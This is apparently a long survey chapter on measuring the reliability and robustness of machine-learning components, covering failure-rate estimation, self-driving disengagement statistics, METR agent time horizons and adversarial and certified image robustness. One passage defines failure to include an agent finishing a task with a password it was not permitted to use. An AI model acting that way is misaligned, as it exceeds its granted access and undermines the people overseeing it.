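Counting failures requires a specification that determines whether any given output is acceptable. The law comes close to providing one for a program that calculates income tax, but nobody can write a similar rule for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, lists specification as one of seven main challenges. However, a reliability test needs much less than a full rule. Testers can check whether a car stops before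 it reaches a person on every run on a track, without defining which pixels show a person. The difficulty remains in borderline cases, such as whether the detector should report a person on a poster.

Testers can independently calculate the correct answer for each tax return, but for images they rely on people's labels, and at low failure rates labelling mistakes can outnumber the detector's. If a detector fails on 1 image in 10,000 and the labellers on 1 in 1,000, a test of 30,000 images will contain about 3 detector failures and 30 wrong labels. Rechecking every image where the label and the detector disagree will expose most of the wrong labels, but it will miss images that both got wrong, because the two agree. Generated text is even harder to test, since a question can have many acceptable answers.

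Growth models assume that a failure leads programmers to a fault they can remove. This is true of some faults in learned components, such as a preprocessing step that swaps two colour channels, but others have no location in the code. Delseny and colleagues describe three sources of error in any trained model: the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right rule, the training data are only a sample, and the training procedure may not find the best fit. The problem predates modern machine learning. Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, pointed out that planning software could fail to produce a plan by its deadline even after programmers had removed every bug.

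Retraining may fix a failure without anyone finding its cause, but it can also change the model's output on unrelated inputs. Suppose a detector fails on 1,000 images in a large test set, and retraining fixes 300 of these failures but creates 250 new ones. The total falls by only 5%, and more than a quarter of the remaining failures are new. Fixes to conventional software can also create new failures. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, some large programs eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to do harm as good. But a programmer can often trace which parts of a program use the changed code, while there is no comparable way to trace which of a network's outputs retraining may have changed.

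The rule of three also requires the software version to stay fixed. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* states that the probability of failure on demand must be constant over the product's service life. A model whose training ends before release can meet this condition as well as any other program can, and Delseny and colleagues restricted their study to such models. Frequent updates violate this condition. If a component handles 1,000 demands a day and its developer replaces it every week, no version handles more than 7,000 demands, so even a week without failures supports an upper bound of only about 1 in 2,300 on the probability of failure on demand.

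A change in the operational profile can invalidate a good test result even if the component stays the same. All three models that Musa and Ackerman describe assume a constant profile. Suppose a car's detector passes 30,000 test demands without a failure, 300 of them (1%) on rainy nights. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for the whole test, but 3/300, or 1%, for rainy nights alone. If the manufacturer then sells the car in a region where a fifth of the driving takes place on rainy nights, the test does not rule out an additional 0.2 × 1%, or 1 failure in 500 demands, from those nights alone. An engineer who kept the results for each kind of demand could recalculate the bound for the new profile, unless it includes a kind of demand that the test profile left out, as the standard pedestrian tests left out reflective strips.

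The Goel–Okumoto model treats failure as an exception that repair will eventually eliminate, because its failure intensity tends to zero. A learned component, by contrast, usually has an error rate that its developers accept. With an error rate of 1%, the probability of handling 1,000 demands without a mistake is about 0.004%, so the classical reliability figure is almost zero and of little use to a buyer. Engineers can get a more useful figure by counting only errors that get past later checks and affect the whole system, or by counting serious failures separately. Conventional practice already allows for both. Musa and Ackerman proposed severity classes, and their model for unchanging software has a constant, nonzero failure intensity.

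### The case for keeping the classical discipline

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that engineers should keep the established methods and reinterpret their terms. They say a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. "Our assistant is 99% reliable" has none of these, whereas a usable claim might be that a named version of the assistant, when tested on English-language invoices from existing suppliers, sent fewer than 1 in 1,000 to the wrong account.

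Their definition of failure covers how a system works as well as what it produces. An agent fails if it completes a task using a password it had no permission to use, and a language model fails if it reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning. A system succeeds if it recognises that it lacks the evidence for an answer and refers the question to a person. This last rule is sensible but needs a limit, since a system that referred every question to a person would never fail.

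Like failure, other reliability terms change meaning for learned components. Testers can measure use in miles, hours of work or calls to software tools instead of processor time. Stress on a component can come from reworded questions or corrupted data. Repair includes retraining a model and tightening the rules on what it may do. Evidence of reliability no longer applies once the configuration changes, and Pan and colleagues count prompts, tools and reference documents as part of the configuration, along with the model. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part seems to have broken, and testing the language model alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

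To show that older statistical methods still work, one study analysed reports from companies testing self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. It defined a failure as a disengagement, meaning that the car left autonomous mode, whether or not it crashed.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (not distinguishable from zero) |
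| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (not distinguishable from zero) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. Its small improvement looked more convincing in a simpler analysis, which assumed that the monthly counts varied around the trend only as much as counts of independent random events would. The actual variance was about twice that, and after Pan and colleagues corrected for it, they could no longer distinguish the improvement from chance. Comparing rates rather than raw counts and checking the variance before trusting a trend are both familiar practices in conventional reliability engineering, and they carry over easily to systems with learned components.

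The example is weaker evidence that retraining works like repair. The cars' software and routes could both change during the two years, so the figures describe each company's testing programme rather than any one version of its software. Disengagement counts also exclude dangerous behaviour that did not lead to a takeover, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

Their claims about definitions, operating conditions and measures of use are well supported. Delseny and colleagues stress that machine learning is inherently random while conventional software is essentially deterministic, but this difference matters less for reliability than it might seem, because the classical theory already treats the inputs as random, and the failure probability p can average over random outputs too. The rule of three works for a neural network just as it does for a tax program, provided the version is fixed, the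 demands are independent and representative, and someone can judge whether the answers are correct.

Retraining can be called a repair, but it may not meet a key assumption of reliability growth models. Butler and Finelli explained that these models are attractive because they estimate the reliability of a repaired program before anyone has tested it. The estimate assumes that each repair has much the same effect as earlier ones. There is little reason to expect this of retraining, and Pan and colleagues do not rely on it. They want developers to test after each change and compare failure rates before and after. That is sound practice, but it requires most of the testing that growth models were meant to avoid. They also propose retesting only the "affected parts", which is practical when a developer replaces a search tool but much less so after retraining, when any output may have changed.

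The data needed to answer this question for agents do not yet exist. Pan and colleagues found controlled experiments and collections of incident reports, but no public record that links failures in real use to the software version and the amount of work done. A failure rate can't be calculated without the amount of work, since a hundred reported failures could come from a thousand tasks or a hundred million.

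## Estimating how often a learned component fails

The simplest estimate of a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of demands. For a classifier, this is the error rate on a test set. It is a good estimate only if the test set contains each kind of demand in the same proportion as real use. Also, a model's result on one test image is little evidence of how it would do on slightly different images from the same camera. Engineers have tried to improve the estimate by separately estimating how often each kind of demand occurs and how often the model fails on it. They can also count failures per mile for cars, or per hour of work for agents that carry out long tasks.

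### Dividing the inputs into cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, proposed a method that does this on a very fine scale. They treat each input as a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the input, and divide that space into small cells. Let wᵢ be the probability that the next input falls in cell i, which comes from the operational profile, and qᵢ the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell. The probability of failure per input is then

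F = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Take an invented pedestrian detector with only three cells, one for each kind of driving condition.

| Cell | Failure rate | Share of demands at first | Contribution to F | Share later | Contribution to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.0007 | 0.60 | 0.0006 |
| Dusk | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Rainy night | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.15 | 0.0300 |
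| Total | | 1 | 0.0132 | 1 | 0.0331 |

Rainy nights make up a twentieth of the demands but cause three quarters of the failures. Halving the failure rate on clear days would reduce F by less than 3%, while halving it on rainy nights would reduce F by 38%. If the manufacturer sells the car in a wetter region, where rainy nights replace some of the clear days, F becomes two and a half times as high although the model has not changed.

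An uncertain profile can therefore add more uncertainty to F than a small test set does. If the manufacturer knows only that rainy nights will make up 2% to 15% of demands, F could be anywhere from 0.0072 to 0.0331, and more test images would not narrow that range.

Zhao and colleagues use far smaller cells than these, so that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They rely on an earlier observation that, in common image collections, images with different labels are always at least some minimum distance apart. Their main example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility to classify points on a square with sides of length 1. They estimated the minimum distance from the closest points with different labels and chose cells 0.004 wide, which gave 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.

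Kernel density estimation provides the weights. It spreads a small amount of probability around each observed input and adds up the results to estimate the density of inputs. The density at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's size, gives wᵢ. This step needs no labels, so a company could use raw recordings from its products in service.

One method estimates the failure rate in a cell of the input space by drawing random inputs from the cell and counting how many the model gets wrong. Any labelled data in the cell supply the correct answer. If the labels conflict, the method cautiously assumes that the model always fails there. Many cells contain no data, and in those the method treats the model's own most common answer as correct.

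This vote is the weakest step. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, that answer wins the vote and the estimated failure rate is zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the vote works only if the model does better than random guessing in every cell, and that people may need to label regions where it does not.

### What the cell experiments found

Zhao and colleagues compared their estimates with ordinary test error on three sets of points and two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (photographs in ten classes).

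| Data | Ordinary test error | Cell-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial points | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial points | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.44% |

They interpret the low estimates for the three sets of points as a sign that these models are robust, but the estimates may well be low because the vote in empty cells hides failures. The method assumes that the data come from the operational profile, in which case ordinary test error estimates the same quantity F, so the two figures should roughly agree. Instead, the cell-based estimate is almost ten times lower than the test error for the sparse points but only one and a half times lower for the dense ones, as one would expect if missing data were the cause.

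Zhao and colleagues' upper bound for the Siemens data looks wrong. They add 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate to get a bound with 97.5% confidence, and report a variance of 0.000004 and a bound of 0.004899. But a variance of 0.000004 means a standard deviation of 0.002, which would put the bound at about 0.0088. The published bound is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. The calculation also treats the errors in all the weights and failure rates as independent, which they concede is hard to justify.

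Images have too many possible cells to test. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so splitting each pixel's range in two would produce about 10²³⁶ cells. Zhao and colleagues instead trained a second network to compress each image into 8 numbers for MNIST or 16 for CIFAR10, divided that smaller space into cells, and tested only the most common ones. They sampled images from each of these cells and measured how often small changes to the pixels caused a mistake. Testing CIFAR10 took 6.74 seconds per cell, or about 43 hours for 23,000 cells. They did not calculate a confidence bound for either dataset.

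The image estimates are higher than the test error because the models misclassified slightly changed versions of images that they had classified correctly. It is unclear how many of these mistakes would happen in use, because the method treats all small changes within a cell as equally likely, whereas images from a real camera vary in particular ways, such as in lighting.

Testing only common cells also limits how strong a claim the method can support. If the tested cells cover 99% of demands and a cautious engineer assumes that the model always fails on the rest, the untested 1% alone adds 0.01 to F. The result therefore cannot support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

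The weighted sum is useful even without these techniques. An engineer could define a few dozen cells by light, weather and type of road, have people label images from each, and recalculate F whenever the profile changes. The estimate would average over differences within each cell, so it could still miss the effect of something like reflective clothing, but it would not rely on the model to evaluate its own output.

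### Counting failures by the mile

A manufacturer can also count the failures of a whole car on real roads. The car then meets demands in their true proportions, at least for the routes driven, and nobody has to label images. But severe failures are so rare that estimating their rate this way takes an enormous amount of driving.

In *Driving to safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it meets a target of one per 100 million miles. With one fatal crash along the way, it would need about 474 million.

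The Californian records that Pan and colleagues analysed imply that Waymo's cars drove about 2.7 million miles in two years. Even with no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would have been 1.1 per million miles, more than 100 times the target.

Comparing more common events, such as minor crashes, takes less driving. Suppose human drivers on certain roads have one crash per million miles, and an automated fleet has 10 crashes in 20 million miles on the same roads, which is half the human rate. If the fleet's crashes are independent, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.27 to 0.93 crashes per million miles, so the fleet appears to be safer. The comparison is fair only if both groups drive in similar conditions and report the same kinds of crash. It also doesn't establish that the fleet has fewer fatal crashes, because the mix of minor and severe crashes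 may differ. Pan and colleagues warn against pooling collisions with disengagements for a similar reason.

Clustered failures can overturn such a result. If ten crashes happen in ten unrelated situations, they provide more information than ten crashes caused by the same confusing junction. To allow for clustering, Pan and colleagues first fitted a model in which the expected number of disengagements in month t is

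miles driven × e^(α + βt),

where α sets the initial rate and β is the monthly trend. They then measured how far the actual counts strayed from the expected ones:

φ = (1/d) × Σ (actual − expected)² / expected,

where d is the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. Independent events should give a φ of about 1. If φ is larger, the standard errors have to grow by a factor of √φ.

In the invented comparison, a φ of 2 would widen the fleet's interval to 0.21 to 1.20 crashes per million miles. The interval would then include the human rate of 1, so the fleet's apparent advantage could be due to chance.

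Pan and colleagues found a φ of only about 1.1 for Cruise and Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo, so Waymo's slight improvement could have been due to chance. Pony AI's counts were even more clustered, with a φ of 2.99, but its β of −0.146 was still more than three times its corrected standard error of 0.042. The correction adjusts the standard errors for clustering but doesn't explain the clustering. Pan and colleagues suggest that changes in the fleet or its routes may have caused it, and that other statistical models might represent it better.

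Failures can also cluster because one causes another. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers introduced errors into a car's object detection and position estimates. Models that treated the modules as independent fitted the results less well than a model in which an error in one module temporarily raised the error rate in the others.

### Long tasks and compounding errors

Dependence between failures also matters for agents, which may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. An agent that can't recover from a mistake finishes an n-step task with probability sⁿ if each step succeeds independently with probability s. At 99% per step, it finishes about 37% of 100-step tasks. To finish 90% of them, it would need about 99.9% per step.

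An agent that can recover from its mistakes is considerably more likely to finish a long task. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, its effective success rate is 99.9% per step, so it finishes about 90% of 100-step tasks.

Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying success rates unless there is evidence that failures are independent. If an agent's mistakes are concentrated in a few hard tasks, it will finish more tasks than this calculation predicts. But shared weaknesses make redundancy less effective. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but two copies of the same model might miss the same 10%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

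Real tasks rarely divide neatly into steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead. He measured a task by how long it takes a person, not the agent, and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of it. This chance is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with the length t of the task, as in radioactive decay:

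S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as h, and 99% of the time on tasks one sixty-ninth as long.

### METR's time horizons

The data behind Ord's proposal came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff time skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually run each agent six times on every task. They then fit a curve of the agent's success rate against task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

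These horizons have grown quickly. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In January, METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals are wide because METR had few very long tasks and the best models could already do most of them. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours from this task set are unreliable.

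In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

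The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% ones. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, relays METR's 80% figures of 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 20 minutes for o3, whose 50% horizon was 1 hour 32 minutes. With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizons would be about 44 minutes for GPT-5 and 30 for o3, so both models were less dependable on short tasks than their half-lives suggested.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

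Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = e^(−(t/b)ᵏ).

Here b sets the scale and k sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The analysis found that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. For people, it was about 0.37.

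The choice of curve greatly affects estimates at high reliability. For a model with GPT-5's 50% horizon, a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes, close to the measured 25. But its 99% horizon is 7 seconds, compared with 2 minutes for a constant hazard. METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR does not report them, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

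The hazard rate measured across tasks can fall with task length even if the agent becomes no less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The hazard rate is constant within each task, but average success falls from 100% to 73% over the first hour of length and only from 45% to 36% between four hours and eight. The decline slows because the agent fails almost all the hard four-hour tasks, so nearly all its successes at that length are on easy ones.

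METR's results suggest that tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve like METR's can't rule out a hazard rate that rises during each task, however precisely the curve is measured. But repeated runs can help. If the hazard rate is constant within tasks, two runs both succeed on tasks of length t as often as one run succeeds on tasks of length 2t. The task length at which one run succeeds equally often is shorter than 2t if the rate rises and longer if it falls.

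In METR's data, Ruiqi Zhao found no model with a clearly falling hazard rate. For all five leading models in the older data release, the results pointed to a rate that rises at least part of the time. In the newer release, the main analysis pointed to the same pattern for nine of ten leading models, but an analysis of only the tasks with measured human times did so for none of them. The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. Task difficulty may also grow faster than the time people need, which would look the same as a rising hazard rate in these data. Separating the two explanations would take experiments with the same task at several lengths. For now, an hour of work without a mistake is not a good reason for engineers to relax their supervision of an agent.

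The time a task takes a human may be a poor measure of exposure to failure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten because they describe tasks of typical difficulty, and hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it.

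The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the rate of progress is much better established than any model's horizon.

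A horizon is an average over METR's choice of tasks, just as F is an average over cells, and a company's own work may have a very different mix. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated that 80% horizons on real work were 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google than METR-style figures for matching models. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR-style figures from a general index of AI capability instead of using direct measurements. It is still plausible that horizons are shorter on real work, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained with clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones.

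## Measuring robustness to changed and hostile inputs

Failure rates and time horizons describe how a system performs under the demands engineers expect. To measure how it performs when those demands change, the tester chooses a perturbation set, a stated collection of changes to the input or its surroundings, and then decides whether to report the worst or the average result across that set.

Let B(x) contain every changed version of an input x that the set allows. Let c(x′) be 1 if the model handles version x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For n test inputs, worst-case accuracy is

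W = (1/n) Σ min c(x′), with the minimum over every x′ in B(x),

and average accuracy is

V = (1/n) Σ E[c(x′)], with x′ drawn at random from B(x).

An input counts towards W only if the model is right about every version of it. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 foggy versions of each of 100 photographs, and a detector misses the pedestrian in one version of each photograph. Then V is 99.9% and W is zero.

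The average suits changes such as weather, which nobody selects to make the detector fail. It requires a probability for each change, just as an operational profile requires one for each kind of demand. The worst case requires no probabilities and suits attacks, where someone can search for the one version of an input that makes the detector fail.

The two figures can differ this much in practice. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 image classifiers. One network, trained in the ordinary way on the CIFAR-10 photographs, classified 94.9% of unchanged images correctly. It kept 97.6% of its correct answers when random noise altered each pixel by up to 3% of its range, but none when an attack program searched for the most damaging small change to each image. *PRBench* also used an intermediate measure, the share of images on which a model withstands at least 99% of random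 changes, and the same network scored 89.8%.

### Attacks as measuring instruments

Most worst-case evaluations of image classifiers test for local robustness, meaning that the answer stays correct for every image within a short distance of the original. Testers usually limit either the largest change to any one pixel value (the ℓ∞ distance) or the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ2 distance). Common ℓ∞ limits are 8 brightness levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

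Nobody can try every image within such a limit. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can take 17 values, there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions. The tester instead runs an attack, a program that searches for a version on which the model fails. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust for that image, but an attack can also miss a harmful version that exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on W, and a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is.

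*PRBench* includes a network whose measured robustness varied widely with the search used to attack it. The network's training had concentrated on the most damaging samples of random noise. It scored 42% against a ten-step search, 33% against the same search with twenty steps, and zero against a search with a slightly different goal.

Some defences look strong only because they make the model's gradient uninformative. Many attacks use the gradient, which indicates how each pixel affects the error, so they can fail even when the model is no more robust. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to have this fault, but with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

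Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and count an image as robust only if all four fail. According to *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, AutoAttack exposed more failures than the original publications had found for almost every model. More recently, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists ImageNet classifiers that scored between 2.3 and 6 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under a single attack. One classifier led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under the single attack but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. The second difference is only seven of the 1,000 test images and could be chance, but the lead under the single attack clearly did not prove that the first classifier was more robust.

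Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the leading scores on *RobustBench* as of July 2026:

| Images | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The leading models date from 2024, and the ranking has none newer. All of them are somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs than the best classifiers without such training. Their robustness scores are also upper bounds, because developers can tune a defence to a fixed set of attacks. *RobustBench* therefore invites outsiders to submit attacks designed for a particular model.

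### Mathematical guarantees

A guarantee covers every change in the set, including those that no attack has found. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a guarantee that works for a classifier of any size. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change an answer that has a large majority.

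Let p₁ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer and p₂ an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change whose ℓ2 length is less than

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and a classifier answers "pedestrian" for 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies. Allowing for chance in the sample, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.89, so p₂ is at most 0.11. Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23 and Φ⁻¹(0.11) is about −1.23, which makes r about 0.61. An attacker could change 100 of the image's values by 15 levels out of 255 each without altering the answer.

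Yet this guarantee doesn't cover making the whole image almost imperceptibly brighter. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Raising each by one level changes the image by a distance of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5, more than twice r. The classifier would very probably still classify the image correctly, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the calculation behind the rule of three gives a lower bound on p₁ of only 0.99993, at 99.9% confidence, so r can't exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet photograph this way took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. In 2019 they could certify correct answers for 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a deployed product also has to classify many noisy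 copies of every image it receives.

Formal verification works on the network itself and needs no sampling. A typical tool starts with the range of values each pixel may take and calculates, layer by layer, the range each unit can produce. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change can alter the answer. The calculated ranges are often too wide to show whether a change could alter the answer, so the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

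*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the progress of such tools. For one set of problems, Kaulen trained classifiers by a method that makes proofs easier. He then gave α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per classifier. The last column below adds the images on which it ran out of time, since all, some or none of them may be robust.

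| Images and largest change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved correct and robust | Possible worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 35.5–36.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 28.4–32.4% |

In the first two rows, the wide network has the lower proved score but may well be more robust. A buyer who ranked the two networks by proved accuracy would partly be ranking them by how easy they are to analyse. For changes of 8/255, the best proved figure in the table is less than half the 75.3% that the *RobustBench* leader scored under attack. These two figures come from different models, so they give only a lower bound on the first model's worst-case accuracy and only an upper bound on the second's.

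Proofs still cover only small networks and small changes. One problem in the competition concerned camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another used an object detector on images of 52 × 52 pixels, and its proposers had replaced the detector's main network with a much smaller one. The tools can also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from α,β-CROWN.

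### Blur, noise and frost

Tests of ordinary image damage usually report averages. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the best-known one, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The scoring rule appears in an earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018). For each corruption, the tester adds up the model's error rates E at the five severities and divides by the corresponding total for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

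CE = (E₁ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + … + A₅).

The model's overall score is the mean of this corruption error over all 15 kinds of corruption, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the mean.

A model can get a good corruption error just by being accurate on clean photographs. The relative version therefore subtracts the error rates on clean images, E₀ and A₀:

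relative CE = ((E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)) / ((A₁ − A₀) + … + (A₅ − A₀)).

Suppose a new model's error rates in fog are 30, 35, 40, 50 and 60%, and AlexNet's are 60, 65, 70, 80 and 90%. The new model's corruption error is 215/365, or 59%. If the new model gets 20% of clean photographs wrong and AlexNet 45%, subtracting these rates from each model's fog error rates gives a relative corruption error of 115/140, or 82%. Fog still raises the new model's error rate nearly as much as it raised AlexNet's. In tests of real models, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNet networks that followed it.

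The test is meant to estimate how a model handles corruptions it was not trained on, so developers must not train the model on the corruptions in the test. If they do, the score instead measures how well the model has learned those 75 combinations of type and severity.

### New photographs and effective robustness

Blur filters poorly imitate natural shifts such as a new city, a different camera or a change in what people wear. To measure robustness to these shifts, testers collect new images and compare a model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the original test set. Models that are more accurate on the original test set usually do better on the new images too, so a high score on the new images may not result from any special training for robustness.

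*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) separates the two with a measure called effective robustness. The researchers tested 204 models and fitted a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on the new images from ordinary accuracy, using only models with no special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy beyond that prediction:

ρ = a₁ − β(a₀),

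where a₀ is accuracy on the original test set and a₁ is accuracy on the new images.

Suppose ordinary models with 80% accuracy typically score 68% on new photographs, and those with 75% typically score 62%. A developer retrains an 80% model by a new method. Its ordinary accuracy falls to 75%, and it scores 66% on the new photographs. Its effective robustness is 4 points (66 − 62), but it scores 2 points lower on the new photographs than the original model, which would have scored 68%. The 2020 study calls this second comparison relative robustness and argues that a useful method has to improve both. At that time few models improved both, and none did so by much.

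Effective robustness also depends on which models define the curve. According to the same study, the trend may take a different form for other shifts or depend on the type of network. For a buyer who will use one car in one city, accuracy on new images from that city matters more than distance from a trend. Effective robustness is mainly useful to researchers who want to know whether a training method improves robustness more than higher ordinary accuracy alone would.

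### What a person could still see

The limits in these tests are mostly conventions. A limit of 8 brightness levels has no particular basis in driving, and ImageNet-C's five severities are no easier to justify. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) proposed basing the limit on human perception. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the model's either. They call the results "reliability requirements", but these are robustness requirements in the sense used here, because they compare performance on changed and unchanged images.

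They first needed a common scale for changes as different as frost and compression, so they used an existing measure of image quality that estimates how much visual information survives. On their scale, 0 means no visible loss and 1 means that nothing useful remains. They chose eight changes from a checklist of hazards for computer vision: shifts in the red, green and blue values, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and random noise.

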